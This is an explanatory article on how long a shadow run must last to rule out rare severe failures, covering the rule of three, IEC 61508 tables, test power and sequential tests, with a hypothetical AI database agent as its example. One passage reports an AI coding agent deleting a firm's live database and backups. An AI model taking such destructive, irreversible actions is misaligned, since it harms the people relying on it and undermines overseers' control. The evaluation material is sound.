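# How long a shadow run must last to rule out rare, severe failures

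## What a shadow run is and what it is asked to show

A shadow run is a trial in which an automated system receives real cases and records what it would do, but cannot act on them. The people or software already doing the job still handle those cases. Engineers also call this a parallel run or shadow mode, and in medicine it is usually called a silent trial. The system can be almost anything that makes decisions in volume, such as a program that sorts X-rays, a controller for a telephone network, or an AI agent, which is a language model with tools for changing files, sending messages or editing a database. An agent's tools must be kept from having real effects during the run. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes a shadow stage in which the agent works on real inputs while all external writes and irreversible actions are blocked.

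Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a shadow trial in the summer of 2024. They wanted software to pick out chest X-rays that might show lung cancer, so that radiologists could read those first. From 1 June to 30 July the software checked 13,802 consecutive X-rays, all requested by family doctors, for 124 kinds of abnormality, and no radiologist or clinician saw the output. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used the results to help choose which of the 124 findings should move an X-ray up the queue. Because the output was hidden, the trial put no patient at risk and doctors could not come to rely on the software. The trial also left the hospitals' routine unchanged, which made approval easier.

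Developers run a system in shadow both to keep the trial safe and because live cases differ from the data on which they tested the system. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis (a swelling of the kidney behind a blockage) in infants. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, fell from an initial 0.90 to 0.50 in its first silent trial, which is no better than tossing a coin. The team found that the ages of the patients, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had shifted. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. For business agents, *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) expects a shadow run to expose missing data, fragile connections between systems, false alarms and the correction work that employees do unnoticed.

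A shadow run usually comes late in a sequence of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it after offline tests and simulations and before a canary deployment, in which the system acts on a small share of real cases. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computing services, proposes letting an agent act more freely only after repeated evidence from shadow and canary stages, and returning it to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers a closely related method, which replays past conversations through a new model.

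So a shadow run is used to decide whether a system should be deployed, but there is no agreed standard for one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for conducting them in health care. Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project to write such guidelines, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. How long a mandatory trial would have to last depends on what it is meant to show.

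### Usually right, better than now, or safe enough

People put three different questions to a shadow run, and the answers need very different amounts of evidence.

A shadow run may be used to check whether a system is usually right. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, silently ran a model that predicted at admission how long a heart patient would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compared its predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months with the actual stays, using accuracy and similar measures. A trial of that size is ample for this purpose, because with about a thousand independent cases, chance moves an accuracy figure by no more than about three percentage points either way in 95 trials out of 100.

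They may ask whether the system is better than the present process. Project Bluebird, a British research programme on air traffic control, planned shadow trials in which AI agents would work on live traffic data so that researchers could compare their decisions with those of human controllers, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. *AI Autonomy Coefficient ($\alpha$)* (2025) scores a system by the share of tasks on which its decision matches that of a person who has not seen the system's decision. A system that falls short of a target score goes back for re-engineering. Agreement is a weak measure of whether the system is better, because it counts every departure from the human decision against the system, even when the human was wrong. It also gives a disagreement over a postcode the same weight as one over whether to erase an account.

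Or they may ask whether a particular severe failure is rare enough to accept. *READY or Not* (2026) builds such a requirement into a test for business agents. Its procedure finds the cheapest arrangement of human oversight that meets set limits on reliability and risk, freezes it, and then tests it on cases that were not used to choose it. A system can be right most of the time, and better overall than the staff it would replace, and still fail such a requirement. Of these questions, the following sections address only the rarity of severe failure, which takes by far the most observation to settle.

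### The database example

As a running example, suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its customer database. During the shadow run, the agent proposes 2,000 changes a day, such as correcting an address, merging duplicate accounts or removing a closed one, while staff do the real work. The company fears a deletion of customer data that nobody can undo. Its managers would tolerate at most one such deletion per 100,000 proposed actions.

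The company and its numbers are made up, but the fear has some basis. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relates an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. He said that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the firm's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, cautions that Crane relied heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong, and adds that the cloud provider later restored all the data.

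A **failure** is the specific severe error that the trial is meant to rule out, which in the example is an unrecoverable deletion. A misspelt street name is an error but not a failure. The PocketOS deletion would not be a failure by the company's definition either, because the data came back. The managers could choose a wider definition and count every deletion that staff would not have made. That would give them more events to count, but the count would no longer measure the permanent losses they fear. No data disappears in a shadow run, so a failure there is a proposal that would have destroyed data for good if someone had carried it out, and somebody has to recognise it as such.

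An **exposure** is one opportunity to fail. Here it is one proposed action, so the run has 2,000 exposures a day. For other systems it might be a conversation, a mile or an hour of flight. The **failure rate**, p, is the long-run share of exposures that end in a failure. The run is meant to provide evidence about p, which is unknown. The **tolerable rate**, p0, is the highest failure rate that the people responsible would accept. In the example, p0 is 1 in 100,000, or 0.00001.

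**Severity** is the amount of harm that one failure does. It decides which errors deserve their own trial, and the worse the failure, the lower p0 should be. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a figure that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite as a model for thinking about agents. The invented company is far more lenient. Its p0 of 1 in 100,000, at 2,000 actions a day, means one unrecoverable deletion every 50 days, or about seven a year. A stricter company would set p0 lower and need a longer trial.

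### The counting model

Suppose that every exposure fails with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. One exposure then passes without failure with probability 1−p. Two in a row pass with probability (1−p) × (1−p), and n in a row with probability

(1−p)^n.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the same expression for test miles driven by driverless cars. When p is small there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1−p is then almost exactly −p, so

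(1−p)^n ≈ e^(−np),

where e is about 2.718. The product np is the number of failures to expect, on average, in n exposures. The chance of a run without failures therefore depends on that one number, and a tenfold drop in the failure rate calls for a tenfold longer run to leave the chance where it was.

An agent whose true failure rate is exactly the company's limit of 1 in 100,000 has an np of 0.02 over one day, and a 98% chance of getting through that day without a failure. Over 50 days it proposes 100,000 changes, so np is 1, which means an average of one failure per run. The chance of no failure is e^(−1), or about 0.37, so more than a third of 50-day runs with this agent would contain none. (The exact formula gives the same value to five decimal places.) Over 100 days, the chance of no failure is 0.37 squared, or about 14%.

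This arithmetic uses a known failure rate to calculate what a trial will probably contain. The company won't know the rate and will have to infer it from the record of a trial.

The model also makes several assumptions. It gives all exposures the same p, though merging two accounts may be far more dangerous than correcting an address. It also makes the strong assumption that exposures are independent, though a single misread instruction could spoil four hundred proposals in one afternoon. The count is right only if reviewers notice every failure. The run is a guide to later use only if the cases and the system stay much the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that these change readily, as suppliers release new versions of their language models, organisations rewrite their instructions to them, and the stock of documents the models draw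 on grows. Later sections test each part of the model.

### Why an accuracy figure does not answer the question

Suppose the company's staff check the agent's proposals and find that 99.9% are correct, which means one error in every 1,000 actions, or two a day. The failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the tolerable rate, if all of those errors are unrecoverable deletions, and zero if they are all misspelt street names. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so it shows only that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. For accuracy alone to show that the failure rate is at most p0, it would have to be 99.999%, and errors of every kind, including trivial ones, would have to be as rare as the company wants deletions to be.

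The table gives long-run figures for three imaginary agents.

| Accuracy | Errors per 100,000 actions | Unrecoverable deletions among them | Compared with the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 100 | 100 | 100 times too high |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1 | exactly at the limit |
| 95% | 5,000 | 0 | below the limit |

The agent with 95% accuracy would frustrate the staff, who would have to correct a hundred mistakes every day, but it is the only one of the three that stays within the limit.

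Rabanser and colleagues criticize the standard tests for AI agents because they report an average success rate, which does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They propose measuring how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, separately from how much harm the breaches do, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the breach frequency and the average weight. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because, they argue, an average would hide rare catastrophes.

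The separation is right, but the safety score on its own can also hide rare, severe failures. An agent that commits a low-severity breach in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, which is also 0.99. Anyone concerned about a particular disaster therefore has to count it separately.

The Greater Manchester trial shows the same gap with real software. Bramley and colleagues estimated that, under the configuration the clinicians finally chose, 99.95% of the X-rays left in the ordinary queue would show no cancer. This figure, the negative predictive value, is high largely because the disease is rare. The calculation assumes that 1% of the X-rays show a detectable cancer, so software that flagged nothing would score 99%. In a set of 1,282 X-rays with visible lung cancer, taken from older hospital records,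 the same configuration failed to flag 53, or 4.13%. The two-month shadow run was too short to find out which of its 13,802 new patients had cancer, so it produced no count of missed cancers.

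## What a run without failures proves

Suppose the database agent has spent 50 days in shadow and proposed 100,000 changes, and the staff have found no unrecoverable deletion among them. The observed failure rate is zero, but an agent whose true rate is right at the company's limit would often have the same record. The company therefore cannot determine the true rate from a clean run, but it can work out which rates are too high to fit the record.

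The margin of error taught in introductory statistics courses can't be used when the record contains no failures. It is 1.96 times the square root of r(1−r)/n, where r is the share of failures in the record and n is the number of actions. When r is zero, the margin is zero whether the record has ten actions or 100,000, which would imply that even ten clean actions prove the agent perfect. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events is small or zero* (1997), an article for emergency physicians, warns that the common approximate methods do not work when a study has recorded no adverse events.

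### Deriving the bound

The chance of a clean run, (1−p)^n, shrinks as the failure rate p rises. With 100,000 actions, an agent that fails twice per 100,000 has about a 14% chance of a clean run. At 3 per 100,000 the chance is 5%, and at 5 per 100,000 it is below 1%. Somewhere along this scale a clean run becomes too lucky to be a plausible explanation. The **upper bound** is the rate at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to a limit that the company chose beforehand. For a **confidence level** C the limit is 1−C, so 95% confidence goes with a 5% chance. Setting

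(1−p)^n = 1−C

and solving for p gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − (1−C)^(1/n).

For 100,000 clean actions and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.00002996, or almost exactly 3 in 100,000.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. With C at 0.95, taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1−p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. Since ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 2.996/n, which statisticians round to 3/n and call the rule of three. After 30 clean exposures, the exact bound is 0.095 and the rule gives 0.100. After 300, the two are 0.0099 and 0.0100, and the difference is negligible in trials of the size the company needs. The approximation and the rounding both raise the bound, so the rule never makes a system look safer than the exact formula does.

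The bound of 3/n holds at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the bound is the failure rate at which a run without failures has a 1% chance. Since ln(0.01) is −4.605, that rate is about 4.6/n, so ruling out the same failure rate takes a trial about 50% longer.

Statistical software may report 3.7/n for the same data and also label it 95%. That figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and ln(0.025) is −3.689. After a clean run the lower end is zero and cannot be too high, but the method splits the 5% before the result is known. The company only wants to know how bad the agent could be, so it can put the whole 5% at the upper end and use 3/n. It should state this choice, because using 3.7/n would add more than a month to its trial.

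### The rule in medicine

The rule became widely known through medicine, where a surgeon or a drug company often has a short record with no disasters in it. Louis published a note on the problem in *The American Statistician* in 1981. Two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, under the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

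*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an earlier example about a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make an image clearer. Long use has shown that the standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on the first 167 patients given a new agent lists no such reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. The report is hardly any evidence that the new agent is safer, because 167 patients given the old agent would have a 78% chance of having no serious reactions either. To bring the upper bound down to the old agent's risk, doctors would have to treat 2,000 patients without a serious reaction.

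In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule and recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was spreading fast at the time, and surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. Eypasch and colleagues examined well-known reports on keyhole removals of the appendix and the gall bladder. None of the reports mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the report. By the rule, those bounds correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 operations. One report had called keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered that statement premature or even irresponsible if it rested on a single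 study.

A change in hospital routine raises the same difficulty as a new operation. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that runs short of beds with heart monitors and moves its low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has been harmed. The upper bound on the risk of harm is still 3 in 100, even though six months may feel like a thorough trial to the staff.

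### How long the database trial must last

To plan a trial, the company turns the rule round. It wants the bound to be no higher than the tolerable rate p0, so it needs

n = 3/p0

clean exposures. With p0 at 1 in 100,000 that makes 300,000 proposed actions, or 150 days at 2,000 a day. The exact formula gives 299,572 actions and saves a few hours.

| Tolerable rate | Clean actions needed (95% confidence) | Time at 2,000 actions a day |
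|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,500 days (about 4 years) |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 15,000 days (about 41 years) |

As a rule of thumb for the table, the trial must last three times as long as the average gap between failures that the company would accept. Its managers would accept one lost record every 50 days, so they must watch for 150 days. If they would accept only one every ten years, they would have to watch for thirty years. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million failure-free miles for driverless cars comes from the same calculation.

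The company cannot shorten the trial by choosing a different unit. A reader of *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, an online explanation of the rule, was puzzled that 200 pages without a typing error and 200 sentences without one both give a bound of 1.5%. The reply was that the first bound is on errors per page and the second on errors per sentence. Similarly, if the managers count the agent's days instead of its actions, 150 clean days give a bound of 3/150, or one bad day in 50, which is the same limit in another unit.

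Adding bounds together, however, can give a looser bound than the evidence supports. Suppose a team fears two disasters besides deletion, such as sending a customer's records to a stranger and locking every user out, and 300,000 actions contain none of the three. The rule of three bounds the rate of each disaster at 1 in 100,000, and these bounds add up to 3 in 100,000. But because none of the disasters occurred, the rule also applies directly to their combined rate, which it bounds at 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism of the rule, whose pessimism compounds when people combine several of its results.

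### The tables in IEC 61508

Industrial safety engineers have had such numbers in print for years. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a reactor vessel overheats. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Annex D of the standard's seventh part sets out how much failure-free history existing software needs to qualify for each level. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce its table, which has these requirements at 95% confidence:

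| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion |

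The columns for demands apply to functions that act only when called on, and the columns for hours apply to functions in constant use. Each requirement is 3 divided by the strict end of the band. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) divide by the lenient end in a similar table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, so their requirements are ten times smaller. For a SIL 4 function in constant use, the strict end requires about 340,000 years of operation and the lenient end about 34,000. The choice of end affects the requirement far more than the choice between 95% and 99% confidence, which only changes the 3 to 4.6.

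Ladkin and Littlewood accept the arithmetic but object that Annex D is "sparse and sometimes misleading" about when it applies. Safety assessors have told them that a fair number of developers just want to "put in the numbers". In their example, a client offers logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system as proof of SIL 3. But what an operating system does in one hour can depend on everything that has happened since start-up, so the hours are not separate trials with the same chance of failure. A whole session from start-up to shut-down might serve as one trial, but the exact sequence of inputs will hardly ever occur twice, and the count is valid only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, concludes that a proof of this kind looks close to infeasible for an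 operating system, although Annex D names operating systems as software for which its approach is particularly appropriate.

The logs may also leave out the condition that triggers a failure. Ladkin describes software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working. A run with a good signal would not have exposed this weakness, however long it lasted.

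Daniels and Tudor go further and reject the counting model for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 1 in 11,680 hours with 95% confidence, and the program would fail the next day. They would rather rely on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. (Tudor's company, D-RisQ, makes a tool for this.)

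Their example shows that the count shouldn't be used without thought, but not that the count is always wrong. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that engineers have used the same statistics successfully on software that protects British nuclear power stations. Ladkin's article explains that such software suits the model because it can start from a fixed state, respond to a short stretch of readings and then reset itself, so that one response has no influence on the next. By that standard, the count suits an agent that begins each database change afresh better than one that carries notes from task to task.

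IEC (2026) lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D among the changes in the third edition of part 7. Voting on that edition is due to close on 13 November 2026.

### When the run contains failures

Daniels and Tudor also hold that engineers must restart the count whenever they observe a failure. This is right if the engineers then repair the software. Suppose a program fails ten times in ten thousand hours and engineers fix the defect after each failure. The final version has no known defects, but nobody has watched that version run for ten thousand hours. If nobody changes the system, the count can continue, and the company can still calculate a bound.

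The method is the same as before, with one adjustment. In place of the rate at which a clean run has a 5% chance, the company looks for the rate at which a run with *this many failures or fewer* has a 5% chance. Write m for np. The chance of no failure is then e^(−m), and the chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). After one failure, then, the equation is

e^(−m) × (1+m) = 0.05,

and its solution is m = 4.74, so the bound is 4.74/n. Adding the chances of exactly two and exactly three failures gives the other rows below.

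| Failures in the run | 95% upper bound | Bound after 300,000 actions | Actions needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.00 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.58 in 100,000 | 474,000 | 237 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.10 in 100,000 | 630,000 | 315 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.58 in 100,000 | 775,000 | 388 |

With a single deletion in 300,000 actions, the observed rate is a third of the company's limit, but the upper bound on the true rate is more than 50% above that limit. The run therefore hasn't shown that the agent is good enough, though it may well be.

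If the company would extend the trial to 237 days after a first deletion, it has to decide so before the trial starts and allow for it in the calculation. An agent that fails at exactly the tolerable rate has a 5% chance of passing by completing 150 days without a failure. Allowing another 87 days after one failure adds 2.6 percentage points to its chance of passing, which makes 7.6% in all. A second extension after a second failure would raise the figure again. Each bound in the table has 95% confidence only for a run whose length did not depend on its results.

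### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level describes how reliable the method is over many trials. If the company could repeat the trial many times and calculate a bound each time, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the agent's true failure rate, whatever that rate is. The method includes the bounds for runs with one or more failures, even if the company only ever sees a clean run.

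*The Rule of Three and Confidence Intervals* describes this problem in checking the rule by simulation. The usual check is to fix a true rate, generate many sets of data and count how often the interval contains that rate. But the rule of three covers only data with no failures, so for a given n it always gives the same bound, which is either always above the true rate or always below it. The simulation can show 95% coverage only if it also includes runs with failures and their bounds.

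So a clean run of 150 days does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose a supplier makes 1,000 agents that each fail 1.2 times in 100,000 actions, slightly more than the company allows. About 27 of them will complete 300,000 actions without a failure. The company will correctly calculate a bound of 1 in 100,000 for each of these, with 95% confidence, but none of them meets the limit. If all the supplier's agents were well within the limit, every agent with a clean run would be safe, yet the record and the calculation would be the same. The probability that a particular agent is safe also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the trial, which a later section covers.

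Experts make this mistake too. Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement, an interpretation that the 27 agents rule out.

The upper bound also differs from a best guess at the failure rate, and treating it as one can be dangerous. Winkler and colleagues give the example of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her family needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, which affects about 1 baby in 250,000, and that depended on how often the test raised a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate was zero, as in the record, she certainly had it. If the rate was 3 in 13,000, the rule-of-three bound, her chance of having it was below 2%. Winkler and colleagues estimated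 the rate from the record and expert opinion, which put her chance at about 5%. Assuming a high false-alarm rate is cautious when judging the test, but here it understated the danger to the child.

A bound above the tolerable rate is not evidence against a system either. After 50 clean days, the database agent has a bound of 3 in 100,000, three times the company's limit, but an agent that could never delete anything would have the same bound after the same run.

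## The chance that a trial catches a bad system and passes a good one

The upper bound helps interpret a finished trial. To plan one, the company also needs to know how likely the trial is to catch a bad agent and pass a good one. A **false pass** means accepting an agent whose failure rate is above the tolerable rate, and a **false rejection** means rejecting one whose failure rate is below it. **Power** is the probability that the trial leads to the right decision about an agent with a given true failure rate. It varies with that rate, since a very bad agent is easier to catch than a slightly bad one.

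Military testers call the risk of a false pass consumer risk and the risk of a false rejection producer risk, because the first falls on the buyer and the second on the seller. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the office that oversees operational testing for the US Defense Department, asks planners to plot the probability of passing against the true reliability. It sets no default for either risk and leaves the choice to each programme. For the database company, a false pass means lost records, and a false rejection means that staff keep doing work a good agent could have done, perhaps for years.

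### What 150 days can reveal

Under the simplest rule, the agent passes if it proposes 300,000 changes without an unrecoverable deletion. If such deletions occur at a rate of p per proposed change, the chance that the run contains at least one is 1 − e^(−300,000p).

| True failure rate | Average number of failures in the run | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
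| 1 in 1 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03 | 3% |

With a tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000, this protects the company well. An agent at twice the limit would pass only about once in 400 trials. But suppose the company feared something worse than a deletion and would tolerate it only once in 10 million actions. An agent that failed this way once in a million actions would be at ten times the limit and still have a 74% chance of a clean run.

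More careful analysis of the record can't make up for a short run. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, prove this for a trial of 1/p observations, where p is the system's failure rate. For an agent at the company's limit, that would be 50 days. The system has at least a 13.5% chance of having no accidents in such a trial, and for small p the counting model gives about 37%. If it has none, its record looks just like that of a system that never has accidents, so any fixed procedure that passes the perfect system must pass the bad one too.

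### What the test costs a good system

The same rule often fails agents that deserve to pass. An agent at half the tolerable rate, which is one unrecoverable deletion every 100 days, has only a 22% chance of getting through 150 days without one. At a tenth of the tolerable rate, the chance is 74%. It reaches 95% only at about a sixtieth of the tolerable rate, or one deletion in more than eight years.

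So a supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to deliver an agent sixty times better than the contract asks for.

### Allowing some failures

Manufacturers who test equipment have long dealt with this by deciding in advance how many failures to allow. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a handbook from the American standards institute, gives the factor by which the tester must multiply the required time between failures to get the length of the test. At 95% confidence, the factors are the same ones used for the upper bounds in the previous section. The handbook warns that the shortest tests are much less "fair" to the supplier, and it recommends raising the number of allowed failures until the test becomes unacceptably long.

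The table compares plans for the database agent. Under each plan, an agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Length in days | Chance of passing at half the tolerable rate | Chance of passing at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 237 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 315 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 388 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 848 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,453 | 94% | over 99.9% |

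If the company thinks its agent fails about a tenth as often as the limit permits, allowing one failure in the trial is worthwhile. It adds 87 days and cuts the risk of rejecting such an agent from 26% to 8%. Allowing a second failure adds another 78 days and cuts the risk to 3%, and allowing more brings little further benefit. If the agent instead fails half as often as the limit permits, a trial with a 90% chance of passing it takes about four years.

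DOT&E's guidance has a similar table for a system tested by the mile, with the consumer risk held at 10%. Testers who allow one failure in 7,780 miles would wrongly reject 58% of good systems. If they allow five failures in 18,550 miles, they would still reject 32%. The mileages imply a requirement of 2,000 miles between failures, and the percentages fit a system whose true average is 4,000, so a "good" system here goes twice as far between failures as required.

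Running the trial at several similar companies at once saves days without giving up either kind of protection. NIST points out that ten tools running for 100 hours each count as much as one tool running for 1,000, provided the tools are similar. Three companies with similar databases could run the same version of the agent and together collect 300,000 actions in 50 days. Three copies working on one company's cases would not be an adequate substitute, because they would mostly face the same situations and make the same mistakes.

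A plan that allows one failure uses the same limit on the failure rate as a plan that allows none, but it requires a longer run. Managers may still find it odd to approve an agent that proposed an unrecoverable deletion during its trial, even though they never set the limit at zero. Awkwardly, they also cannot repair the agent without restarting the count.

### Restarting after a fix

The engineers will want to repair whatever caused the deletion. For driverless cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would restart the count after a change to even one line of the planning software. But every restart gives the supplier another try, and each try has its own 5% chance of a false pass.

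Suppose the repairs do nothing and every version fails at exactly the tolerable rate. The chance that at least one of 14 attempts ends in a clean 150-day run is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%. Each failed attempt ends at its first deletion, after 42 days on average. If the supplier keeps trying, it will eventually pass, after an average of 954 days in total. It could then truthfully report a final run of 300,000 actions without a failure.

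Repeatedly restarting the trial helps a very bad agent much less. At twice the tolerable rate, the average wait for a clean run is over 27 years. Restarting mainly lets through agents near the limit, unless a supplier can test many versions at once and show the customer only the one that passed.

The company could guard against this by dividing its 5% among the attempts in advance. It might allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much on each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt would then need 184 clean days, the second 219, and each later attempt 35 more than the one before. Without such a rule, the company should at least ask how many versions failed before this one. If a repair has removed the cause of the deletions, the new version has a better chance than this arithmetic implies, but the company can't assume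 before the trial that the repair worked.

### Looking at the record while the trial runs

Testers will look at the record before the 150 days are up, which does no harm as long as the run is clean. Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* describes a simulation of a production line in which the tester stops just before the first defect and calculates 3/n as an upper bound on the defect rate. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, the bound was at or above the true rate about 95% of the time, because 3/n can fall below the true rate p only if the clean run lasts longer than 3/p, which has a 5% chance. When the simulated tester stopped halfway to the first defect, the bound was at or above the true rate more than 99.7% of the time.

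Extending the trial after a failure gives the agent another chance to pass. For an agent that fails at the tolerable rate, the extension to day 237 after one failure raises the chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and a further extension to day 315 after two failures raises it to 9.4%. If the company kept extending the trial in this way indefinitely, the agent would be certain to pass eventually. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) restates the general rule that an ordinary confidence interval isn't valid if the analyst keeps recalculating it and lets the data influence when to draw conclusions.

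Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, offered a test that does permit this. The company picks two failure rates to compare, say its limit of 1 in 100,000 and a good rate of 1 in a million. Every day it works out how much better the good rate explains the record than the limit does. This ratio starts at 1. A day without a deletion has a probability of 99.8% at the good rate and 98.0% at the limit, so each clean day multiplies the ratio by about 1.018. A deletion is ten times less likely at the good rate, so each one divides the ratio by ten. After d days and k failures the ratio is

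e^(0.018d) / 10^k.

The company accepts the agent when the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/20. If the agent's true rate is at the limit, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the trial lasts. If the company ran many trials of such an agent and stopped each one when its ratio reached 20, the average ratio over all the trials would stay at 1, because the good rate makes some records more likely and others less likely by amounts that balance out. If more than one trial in 20 stopped at 20, those trials alone would push the average above 1. By the same argument with the two rates exchanged, the chance of rejecting an agent at the good rate is also at most 1 in 20.

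Taking logarithms of the rule shows that the agent passes once d reaches (ln 20 + k × ln 10)/0.018, or about 166 + 128k days.

| Failures so far | Accept on day | Reject if the latest failure came by day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 | – |
| 1 | 295 | – |
| 2 | 423 | 89 |
| 3 | 551 | 217 |
| 4 | 679 | 345 |

So an agent that makes one deletion on day 40 and none afterwards passes on day 295. If it makes another on day 80, the trial ends that day with a rejection.

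An agent whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit passes this test about 98% of the time, after 212 days on average. The fixed plan with two allowed failures passes the same agent 97% of the time and takes 315 days. An agent at the limit usually fails the test within about four months. The drawback is that the test has no maximum length. Agents with failure rates between the two chosen rates take longest, about nine months on average for the slowest, and an unlucky trial can take much longer.

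Wald's test answers one question about one limit. The company can get a bound on the failure rate at any time by running the same test for every possible limit p, always against a rate ten times lower, and discarding each limit once its ratio reaches 20. The highest rate that survives after n actions and k failures is

(3.33 + 2.56k)/n.

This is a simple confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines the term as a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, *all* contain the true value. The company can therefore stop on any day and for any reason, even because the latest figure looks good or the budget has run out. However, the bound is somewhat looser. The factor rises from 3.00 to 3.33 with no failures, from 4.74 to 5.89 with one, and from 6.30 to 8.45 with two.

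The simple version's bound also never converges to the true failure rate, however much data comes in. In the formula above, it settles at about 2.56 times that rate. Howard and colleagues attribute this flaw to the use of a single alternative rate. They construct sequences of intervals that do converge, and in their example the intervals stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over sample sizes that span five orders of magnitude. The simple formula is adequate for a company that expects at most two or three failures.

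### A trial of 70,000 infants

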